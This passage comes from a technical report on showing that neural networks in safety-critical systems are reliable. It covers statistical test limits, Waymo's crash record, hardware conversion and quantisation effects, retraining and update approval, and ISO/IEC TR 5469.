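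The rule also assumes that test conditions match those in service. Suppose a car fails once in every 1,000 hours of rain at night and never otherwise. If rain at night makes up 1% of test hours but 10% of hours in service, the car will fail ten times as often in service as in testing.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

To compare a network's error rate per image with a safety limit, engineers have to convert it to a rate per hour or per flight. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the conversion for a network that detects "No Entry" signs at airports and warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft:

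1. The pilots should see the sign anyway, so a failed warning counts as a minor failure. It may happen once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. Engineers divide this allowance among the causes of a failed warning. Missed signs get 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴.
3. The system has time to examine 12 images of a sign while the aircraft can still stop. It confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them.
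4. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If it misses each image independently with probability p, the probability of failure is

P = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. If the network misses one image in ten, P is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is well within the limit. At two signs per four-hour flight, that is one missed sign in 40,000 flight hours.

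A network that is wrong about one image in ten would therefore be good enough if its errors were independent. But they are not, because the 12 images show the same sign in the same light. In the worst case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, and the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and uses the formula only to set requirements, which engineers then have to verify with realistic image sequences. By the 3/n rule, showing that the system misses fewer than two signs in 10,000 takes 15,000 different approaches to a sign without a miss.

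That is feasible because the failure is minor and the system can make several attempts at each sign. Butler and Finelli calculate the error rate allowed without these advantages. If a computer handles ten inputs a second, any wrong answer counts as a failure, and the probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, the computer can get no more than one input in 360 trillion wrong.

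### Dividing the requirement among components

Pai's second step is a common way to make testing more manageable, because engineers can test each component against its own share of the allowance. But if every component has to work, each share is a stricter limit than the one for the whole system. Only redundancy loosens the individual limits, and only to the extent that the components fail independently, which separately trained networks do not.

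Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers usually derive the model of how components interact from the design, so anything missing from the design is also missing from the model. Two components can each meet their limits and still cause an accident together in a way nobody planned for.

### Simulation

Three billion hours of driving is more practical in simulation. If 10,000 machines each simulate driving at 100 times real speed, they finish in about four months. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks each answer judges it correctly.

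Simulation can estimate a camera network's failure rate only if the simulated images cause mistakes about as often as real ones do. If simulated rain is slightly easier to see through than real rain, the test will underestimate the failure rate whether it runs for a thousand hours or a billion. The company can compare simulated scenes with recorded drives, but only for conditions its cars have already driven in.

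Simulation is most convincing when a system makes few decisions and engineers can reproduce its inputs exactly. Butler and Finelli give the example of a program that receives one input a month. If each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can show that the program meets their limit for flight computers. A program that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing at the same speed.

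### Staging rare situations

Most hours of driving are uneventful and provide little information about dangerous situations. Engineers can save time by testing those situations deliberately and allowing for how rare they are:

failure rate = Σ (how often a situation occurs) × (probability of failure in it)

A car might meet a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road once in 10,000 hours. If engineers stage this encounter 3,000 times without a failure, the probability of failure per encounter is below one in 1,000, so the car fails in this way less than once in 10 million hours. Showing this through ordinary driving would take 30 million hours.

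The same idea works in simulation, where it is called importance sampling. If fog makes up 1% of real driving but half of the simulated driving, each simulated failure in fog counts as a fiftieth of a failure. Engineers get many more failures to study without overstating the overall failure rate.

Staging encounters helps less if the failure limit for each encounter is very strict. In BMW's example of a partly blocked lane, the system may fail at most once in two million encounters, so engineers would have to stage six million without a failure. They also need to know how often each situation occurs. If dark-clothed pedestrians are ten times as common as they thought, the real failure rate may be ten times as high. Most seriously, the sum includes only situations that somebody has listed. Ordinary driving is slower, but it can reveal situations that nobody expected.

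### Evidence from before the test

A company knows a good deal about a system before testing starts, including how engineers built it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian methods combine this prior evidence with the test results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will last another t hours with probability

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

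The numbers a and b represent what the engineer believed before the test. If a is 1, b has the same effect as b extra hours of running without failure. Suppose the engineer wants to claim a 50% chance that the system will last a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. Then b has to be 999,000, so nearly all the support for the claim comes from the prior belief.

Such a strong belief needs strong evidence. If all n systems built with a development method have succeeded, and the engineer had no opinion about the method beforehand, the probability that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. Few companies have put ten neural networks through years of safety-critical service, and a new network may differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter.

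*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) shows how much the remaining doubt about a safety analysis adds to the risk. If 90% of newly approved airliner types had at most one accident in ten million flights, but the safety analysis was wrong for the other 10% and they had one in 100, a passenger on a new type would face an accident risk of about one in 1,000 per flight. Almost all of that risk would come from the chance that the analysis was wrong.

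Safe operation reduces this risk. If nobody knows how bad the 10% are, the worst possibility after N safe flights is an accident rate of about 1/N, because a much higher rate would probably have caused an accident already and a much lower one would add less risk. The doubt then adds at most about 0.04/N to the risk of the next flight, or 4 in 100,000 after 1,000 safe flights. This added risk falls below the original one in ten million only after several hundred thousand safe flights.

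Strigini also recommends a backup claim that holds even if the main one is wrong. If other evidence shows that the accident rate would even then be at most one in 10,000, the initial risk in the example falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. A safety channel around a neural network could support such a claim, provided the channel doesn't depend on the same mistaken analysis. Using prior evidence this way is more realistic than using it to justify 10⁻⁹ before a system has flown.

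### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers limits on how far a network's true error rate R can differ from the rate R̂ that developers measure on a set of images. For a finished network and η independent images that it has never seen, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|R − R̂| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

Pai uses this for the sign detector. Developers need 26,393 images to ensure that the probability of the measured rate being wrong by more than 0.012 is at most one in 1,000. Halving the permitted error would quadruple the number of images needed.

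A similar guarantee based on the training images, which the company already has, must cover every network that training could have produced, because training adjusted the weights to fit those images. The simplest method multiplies the right-hand side of the inequality by the number of possible networks. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With a million training images, the formula then allows the true error rate to be up to 333 percentage points above the measured one, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. To reduce the difference to one percentage point, the company would need about 110 billion images.

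More sophisticated bounds count only some of the possible networks or measure their complexity in other ways. The *MLEAP Final Report*, which a consortium of Airbus Protect and two French partners wrote for EASA in 2024, describes tests of several such bounds on aviation tasks. The bounds gave precise results for moderately sized networks but were "inconclusive" for deep ones. The consortium also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights are misleading, because a network that scores better on them may do worse on new data.

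A company with a large network therefore has little choice but to use separate test images to meet EASA's objective on generalisation bounds. The inequality is valid for these images only if they are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the images in service.

### Do the test images represent real use?

The MLEAP consortium spent much of its two-year project looking for ways to check whether data are complete and representative. It drew on more than 80 publications and standards and identified more than 15 factors that affect this. None of the methods it tested could measure even a few of these factors separately, so experts still have to judge each case. Some methods gave useful information about tables and images, but the experiments on speech recordings did not.

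The consortium recommends using both the description of the operating conditions, which helps developers decide what data to collect, and the trained model, whose mistakes can reveal what is missing. This advice is sensible, but it does not give engineers a number to put into the 3/n rule or Hoeffding's inequality.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which cases a network gets wrong. One MLEAP task was to find damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. A detector that misses 5% of dents at random might be acceptable if inspectors look again later, but one whose missed 5% includes every lightning strike has the same score and a much more serious fault. EASA (2024) says the findings will support its rulemaking, although the conclusions are the consortium's own.

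### Waymo's driverless miles

The largest body of service evidence comes from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
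| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that the company must send to the federal regulator, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human figures come from police records and traffic counts. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

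The choice of human benchmark makes a bigger difference between cities. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles. The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day.

Human drivers include people who are drunk or who drive old cars without modern safety equipment, so beating the average driver is a modest standard. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with recent models over 25 million miles and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* adds some outside support. It reports a study by an American insurance institute that covered about 50 million driverless miles and used the institute's own test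 of which crashes the police would have recorded.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than average drivers do. However, it covers a whole service, including several generations of software and the staff who advise the cars remotely, so it does not show how often any one of the neural networks fails. Waymo says the figures do not establish that a new software release is safe enough, and it uses a separate safety case for that. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Ladkin, 2025) quotes Philip Koopman, who also sees many obstacles to concluding from mileage statistics that such cars are acceptably safe.

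### Why the record says much less about deaths

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large difference. Deaths are far rarer than injuries. The American research organisation RAND put the rates for human drivers at 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on RAND's report.

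At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of causing none. This follows from the 3/n rule, which is also why RAND calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. The comparison between Waymo and human drivers is rough because the American average includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's figures cover city streets.

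Showing an improvement takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% lower death rate. That is 18 times Waymo's total. The exact figure is open to dispute because, according to the paper, RAND and others used a statistical approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

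The 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death is encouraging, since many measures that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths. But the figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, a rare kind of failure that usually kills could be missing from the data.

Even this record is too short to show that a system meets aviation's limits. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours. Driving that long without a failure would show only that the rate is below about two failures per ten million hours, roughly 200 times the aviation limit for catastrophic failures.

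### Construction zones on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). In one recent incident, three Waymo cars drove into a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

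Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and no collision occurred. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. The company had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

These incidents do not affect the 82% figure, which compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets. Even if the figure included freeways and somebody had been hurt, the average might hardly have changed. Suppose a car meets a freeway closure once every 100,000 miles and wrongly enters one in 100 of them, which is one wrong entry every ten million miles. If every wrong entry injured somebody, Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles. That would still be 80% below the human rate, but the construction workers would face a serious hazard.

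The incidents also show why a fix needs separate evidence that it works. Waymo had paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. The department said the Highway 101 incident happened despite restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. By the 3/n rule, the cars would have to handle 3,000 different closures without a mistake to show that they wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000. Driving millions more miles on streets without closures would not help, but Waymo could stage many of the closures on a test track.

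## Does the approval survive the move to real hardware and later updates?

Test results describe one version of a network running on one computer. Developers usually train and test a network on powerful machines, then convert it into a program for a smaller computer in the vehicle or device. Later they may retrain it to correct mistakes. Either step can change the network's answers, so the manufacturer has to show that the earlier evidence still applies.

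### How a network changes on the way to the device

Software for training neural networks is too large to review line by line. In 2021, TensorFlow, a popular training package, had more than 9,500 C++ files and 3,000 Python files (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean). After training, a converter removes the parts used only for training and translates the network into a common file format. A compiler then turns that file into instructions for the device's processor.

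Developers often shrink the network too. Quantisation replaces its 32-bit numbers with shorter ones, typically 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, quantisation rounds each one to the nearest of 256 values spaced about 0.008 apart.

Rounding a network's weights can change its decision. Suppose a car brakes if 0.62x₁ − 0.58x₂ is greater than zero, and both inputs are 1. The result is 0.04, so the car brakes. If developers round the weights to 0.6 and −0.6, the result is zero and the car does not brake.

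The order in which a computer adds numbers can also change the result, because it rounds after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100. From left to right, each 0.4 is lost when the sum rounds back to 100, so the total is 0. If the compiler adds the two small numbers first and cancels the two large ones, the total is 0.8. With a braking threshold of 0.5, the same network brakes in the second version but not in the first. Ordinary 32-bit numbers keep about seven digits, so the differences are usually tiny and matter only when a score is very close to the threshold.

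Timing can change too. Neural networks need so many multiplications that developers often run them on an accelerator, a chip that does many at once. Suppose an accelerator usually takes 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes 200. A car at 72 km/h then travels an extra 3.6 metres before reacting whenever the accelerator is slow. An average doesn't show how long the slowest runs take, so engineers need an upper limit on the running time, called the worst-case execution time.

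### How much difference is acceptable?

The strictest requirement is that the converted network gives exactly the same output as the original for every input. Cima and colleagues also describe weaker requirements, such as keeping every output within a small distance ε of the original network's output. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains how to choose ε.

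One of their examples is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error in testing was 0.053, in scaled units, and the limit was 0.07. If conversion changes no output by more than 0.017, the average error cannot exceed the limit. The researchers repeated this calculation for each performance requirement and kept the smallest result, 0.008. They then ran the network in several number formats on 4,288 recorded samples.

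| Number format | Largest change in output | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on a flight processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, but fewer digits) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |

Engineers can do this comparison without knowing the right answers, because they only compare two versions of the network. But it covers only the samples they ran, so an input outside the test set could produce a larger difference. Valot and colleagues leave a proof for all inputs to future work.

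Any such comparison also needs an exact description of what the network should calculate. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. The first gives only the mathematical formulas. The second adds the number format and what happens when a result does not fit, as when a program adds 1 to an 8-bit integer that is already 127. The third also fixes the order of every operation, and the fourth adds the hardware instructions that carry them out. ONNX, a widely used file format for networks, does not specify what happens when a result is too large, but a working group is writing a stricter version for safety-critical systems.

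A company can also avoid part of the problem by repeating its accuracy tests on the finished device. Cima and colleagues favour this when nobody can show that the conversion preserved a property, because the results then apply directly to the program used in flight. However, the tests can be slow because flight computers are not built to process huge test sets.

### The helicopter weight estimator

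Helicopters have no sensor that weighs them in flight, so crews add up the weights of the empty aircraft, fuel, passengers and cargo, using cautious figures. A better estimate would improve terrain warnings and help engineers calculate how much life is left in mechanical parts. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) took a weight-estimating neural network through the second half of EASA's W-shaped process, from the trained model to two processors of the kind used in aircraft. They assumed that the function is design assurance level (DAL) C.

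The network reads 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, twice a second for about 12 seconds during take-off. It is a recurrent network, so it processes the measurements in sequence and carries some information from each moment to the next. The usual design uses exponential functions, which are slow to calculate, and the version the researchers started from also used functions that let some internal values grow without limit. They replaced both kinds of function with a simple rule that limits values to between 0 and 1. They then used bound propagation, a form of formal verification, to check that no intermediate result could become too large for its number format.

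The average error had to stay below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, and it measured 1.9%. For a helicopter with a maximum of 5 tonnes, that is 95 kilograms. The requirement limits only the average, so an occasional estimate could still be wrong by much more. A terrain warning system would also need a limit on these larger errors.

The researchers built nine versions with different compilers, settings and number formats. Eight gave exactly the same output as the trained model for every sample in the test set. The ninth did not, because it used fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step and rounds only once. With two-digit arithmetic, 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 gives 0 if the computer first rounds 1.21 to 1.2, but 0.01 if it rounds only at the end. A stricter compiler setting turned the instruction off, and the outputs then matched.

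The network had one millisecond to produce an estimate. Its program contains only fixed-length loops, so the calculation takes the same number of steps for every input. After measuring its speed on both processors, Valot and colleagues concluded that it was fast enough in this case. They did not calculate the worst-case execution time, which would have to include delays from the processor's memory and other programs.

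This is good evidence that a small network can run unchanged on ordinary flight hardware, but much weaker evidence about camera networks. Cima and colleagues estimate that an object detector handling six 12-megapixel images a second can need around 10 trillion operations a second, which is more than processors with existing certification evidence can provide.

### Predictable code and open accelerators

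ACETONE is a program that converts a trained network into plain C code, which aviation engineers already know how to certify. Each layer becomes a short sequence of operations in a fixed order, so engineers can follow the calculation and estimate its worst-case execution time. The original version uses only one processor core. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four cores.

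For an image network based on the GoogLeNet design, the method lowered the worst-case limit on running time by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion clock cycles. The limit fell by 46% in the part of the network with parallel branches, but two early layers that the method could not split account for more than 80% of the total. At a billion cycles a second, the improved limit is still nearly 27 seconds per image, which is too long for avoiding a collision.

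That limit also applies to a different chip from the one the researchers ran the code on, because their timing tool did not support the chip they used. A company would need a tool that supports its actual hardware. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues recommend multi-core processors as a quick solution for small and medium-sized networks, since aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators.

Larger networks will probably need accelerators anyway. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) is an open-source design for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. It multiplies large tables of numbers in small blocks. Its original compiler rearranged the calculation so heavily that engineers had trouble tracing the result back to the network. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas et al., 2025) presents a simpler compiler that saves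 its intermediate results at each stage, and uses it to run a small digit-reading network in simulators of the chip.

*Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) extends the compiler to layers too large for the chip's own memory, using a modern object detector as the example. This version uses 32-bit integers. Integer addition involves no rounding, so the order in which the chip adds the blocks does not affect the result.

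Engineers still have to check that the compiler's instructions make the chip do the right calculation. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) describes a prototype that proves this for two other accelerators. Such a proof needs an exact description of what each hardware instruction does. The paper found only one project that publishes such descriptions for machine-learning accelerators, and that project covers three chips, including the VTA.

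The operating system also affects timing. Certified real-time operating systems give each program its own memory and guaranteed time on the processor, so a fault in one program cannot stop another. Suppliers already sell them for the highest integrity levels in aircraft and cars. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Avionics design uses ML* reports that Daedalean wrote a small self-contained layer instead of using one. Neither approach makes an accelerator predictable if it schedules its own work.

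### Graphics processors and random bit errors

Graphics processors are the standard hardware for training and are fast enough for camera networks, but Daedalean preferred FPGAs, for reasons explained in an appendix to the joint report. Although EASA's name is on the report, the appendix mostly describes Daedalean's experience. It dates from 2021 but became public only in January 2024.

The appendix checks graphics processors against the objectives in EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020). Companies are supposed to review a chip's known faults, but manufacturers rarely publish them for graphics processors. Daedalean could not get enough information about how the chips work even after signing confidentiality agreements. Manufacturers also replace designs every few years, while aircraft stay in service for decades.

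Timing is hard to predict because the chip distributes work among thousands of small processing units and changes its speed with temperature and voltage. Manufacturers may also sell chips with defective areas switched off, so two chips sold as the same product can have different timing. But a neural network repeats a small number of calculations, which engineers can measure systematically. Daedalean concluded that meeting the timing guidance was "a hard problem to solve", but not impossible.

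Curtiss-Wright's *Overcoming DAL A Infographic* (2025) advertises graphics processors that comply with the European and American hardware guidance. This is the vendor's own claim about components, and an aircraft manufacturer would still have to show that its network runs correctly and on time.

Hardware errors can also change a network. Cosmic radiation, which is stronger at cruising altitude, occasionally flips a bit in a computer's memory. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit number, flipping its last bit changes it by 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. EASA's hardware guidance doesn't cover radiation errors, which companies usually handle separately.

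The common protection is memory with extra check bits, which can correct one flipped bit in a stored word and detect two. The helicopter weight estimator also checks its network's weights at startup against a checksum, a number calculated from the correct values. This detects a damaged file but not a bit that flips during the flight. The network's cut-off rule limits the damage from such a flip because it keeps the estimate within the permitted range however large a network weight becomes, although the estimate could still be wrong.

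### Frozen models in a changing world

Regulators prefer frozen models because the evidence describes the network in use. If a network kept learning in service, its weights would soon differ from the tested ones, and vehicles that each learned from their own journeys would all have different networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that under EASA's guidance, even a change of computer requires the company to work out which objectives it must meet again.

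A frozen model can still get worse because its surroundings change, which engineers call drift. Camera lenses get scratched, a supplier changes a sensor, or electric scooters appear in a city where the developers collected no pictures of them. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. COVID-19 had changed what a typical patient with a fever looked like, and the model was raising too many alarms.

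Fleet monitoring makes drift easier to detect. Suppose a network normally misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the rate doubles. A fleet that meets 10,000 pedestrians a day would have about 20 misses a day instead of 10, and the increase would be clear within a day or two. A single car that meets ten pedestrians a day would need nearly three years to meet 10,000. The company also has to find the misses, which is difficult when nobody labels the images. It can look for indirect signs, such as objects that radar detected but the camera network did not.

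### Why a small update needs a large retest

Retraining a neural network can correct drift, but it can also change answers that have nothing to do with the original problem, because the network uses many of the same weights for every input. This makes it harder to know what to retest than with conventional software, where engineers can trace which functions a changed line of code affects and concentrate their tests there.

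Suppose a detector's score is 0.9 × shape + 0.5 × movement − 1, and the car brakes if the score is above zero. A signpost has a shape value of 1 and, because the car is moving, an apparent movement of 0.25, so it scores 0.025 and the car brakes unnecessarily. Retraining lowers the weight on shape to 0.8, which fixes this by reducing the signpost's score to −0.075. But the score of a pedestrian with a shape value of 1 and a movement of 0.3 also falls, from 0.05 to −0.05, so the car no longer brakes for the pedestrian.

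An update can introduce new errors even when average accuracy improves. If it corrects 50 errors in 10,000 test images and introduces 30 new ones, accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points, but all 30 new errors could involve children. Engineers therefore have to rerun the whole test set, not just the cases they wanted to fix, and examine every image whose answer changed. They also have to repeat the checks on robustness, on the converted program and on any monitor that uses the network's internal values, because those values have changed too.

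Good design can reduce the work of re-approving a retrained network. The helicopter team stores the weights in a separate file, so retraining does not change the program code. It also limits the size of the weights and checks the program for all weights within that limit. A retrained network that stays within the limit cannot cause an overflow, and the evidence about the code remains valid. The team still needs new evidence about accuracy, which depends on the weights.

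### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have gone furthest in planning for updates. Normally, a manufacturer must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if it makes a significant change to an approved device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes when it approves the device. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later.

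In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for making them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers what data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the model, and what result the new version must achieve. The manufacturer can release an update without a new application if the update stays within the plan and passes the tests. The plan does not cover an update that fails the tests or would give the device a different purpose.

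An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe. A plan for software like this could allow retraining on more images, provided the new version does at least as well as the old one on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Using the software to diagnose a new disease would need a separate application.

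The approach is still uncommon. Most of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list by mid-2025 had no such plan, though many of them are older than the law.

If a manufacturer tries 20 retrained models that are no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The plan's test protocol therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or require new test data. The plan works best for changes that the manufacturer can foresee, such as support for another scanner. An unexpected kind of failure may need a change that the plan doesn't cover.

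### Updates and recalls on the road

In the US, carmakers can send new software to their cars over the air without prior approval. If the software has a safety defect, the manufacturer must report it to the federal regulator and correct it for free. The correction is legally a recall even if no car visits a workshop. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars with an over-the-air update that added stronger checks that drivers were paying attention. Four months later the regulator opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because of crashes involving cars that had received it.

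Waymo's first recall shows how one software error can affect a whole fleet. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an unusual angle, and Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Every car with the same software can repeat such an error. An update can also fix every car quickly, and Waymo had updated its fleet before it announced the recall in February 2024.

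A quick software fix can be incomplete. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo had updated the software.

Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few cars first. If 100 cars drive ten hours a day for a week without a failure, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 2,300 hours. Such a trial would catch an update that often brakes for no reason, but it would probably miss one that overlooks a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours.

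Europe requires more before an update goes out. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a carmaker needs an approved system for managing software updates. It must assess whether each update affects anything the authorities checked when they approved the car. If so, the carmaker has to go back to the authorities before releasing the update.

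## Which approaches have already moved into other sectors?

Manufacturers of robots, factory sensors, trains and ships want to reuse safety methods from cars and aircraft. Most of these transfers are still research projects or product announcements. Some have led to certificates, but a certificate may cover only a company's procedures, a chip or a design on paper.

### Extending the general standard to AI

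Many industries derive their safety standards from IEC 61508, so extending it to cover AI could help all of them. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The first attempt at an extension is ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). As a technical report, it contains advice but no requirements, so a product cannot formally comply with it.

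TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes, according to how well existing safety methods work for it:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology with existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of the job, but engineers can identify extra methods that cover the rest.
- **Class III:** existing standards do not work, and nobody knows which extra methods would be enough.

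One component can have parts in different classes. The library code that runs a neural network is usually Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

A separate scale, from A1 to D, describes what the AI is used for. In a factory, the levels might look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, can trigger decisions automatically | Stops a robot arm when a person comes near |
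| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, cannot trigger decisions | Reports that a camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that decides automatically | Helps to write the stopping program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | Sorts test images |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Steers a vehicle that a laser scanner can stop |
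| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | Plans deliveries on another computer |

Class I technology can use the existing standards at every level. Class II technology needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C, which the company has to work out for each case. TR 5469 offers no solution for Class III at any of these levels. All three classes are acceptable at level D, the only level where the AI may keep learning in service.

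This is stricter than the usual argument for a safety channel, which doesn't require anyone to know how the network works. A network that steers a vehicle affects how often the laser scanner intervenes, which is TR 5469's example of level C. To reach level D, the company would have to show that the separation holds whatever the network does.

TR 5469 also does not state how much evidence a trained model needs to count as Class II instead of Class III. Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out that TR 5469 does not link its classes to numerical safety integrity levels (SILs) either. A company that needs SIL 2 therefore cannot look up in the report how accurate its network has to be.

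The successor, TS 22440, will contain actual requirements. Work on these, in Part 1, began in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's listing, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. ISO/IEC records that the comment period for the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and in June NVIDIA still described TS 22440 as upcoming.

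### A camera sensor with a certificate

NeuraSafe, a camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta, is the clearest case of an approved product. It detects people near presses, crushers and robots, and can replace a fence. The Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník reports that the sensor slows a robot when someone enters an orange zone and stops it when they enter a red one. The sensor's computer contains a neural network, according to Brno Region.

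Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that the sensor had been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, and called this a world first for a camera sensor of its kind. Technický týdeník attributes the certification to TÜV, a name used by several German and Austrian testing organisations.

Invanta does not explain what evidence the assessors accepted for the network, which another manufacturer would most need to know. But SIL 1 is low enough for statistical evidence to be practical. For a sensor that has to act often, it allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, running 35 sensors for a year without a dangerous failure would be enough to demonstrate this, provided people entered the zones as often as in normal use. The same test for SIL 3 would take about 3,400 sensors.

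exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), issued on 29 June, covers a conventional ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair at SIL 2. The sensor has to detect people, body parts and hazardous objects above a certain size, so it does not need to distinguish people from objects. Robot makers can buy it to apply the safety-channel approach. All About Industries describes it as a layer beneath a robot's cameras and AI that independently checks whether the surrounding space is clear.

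### From cars to the factory floor

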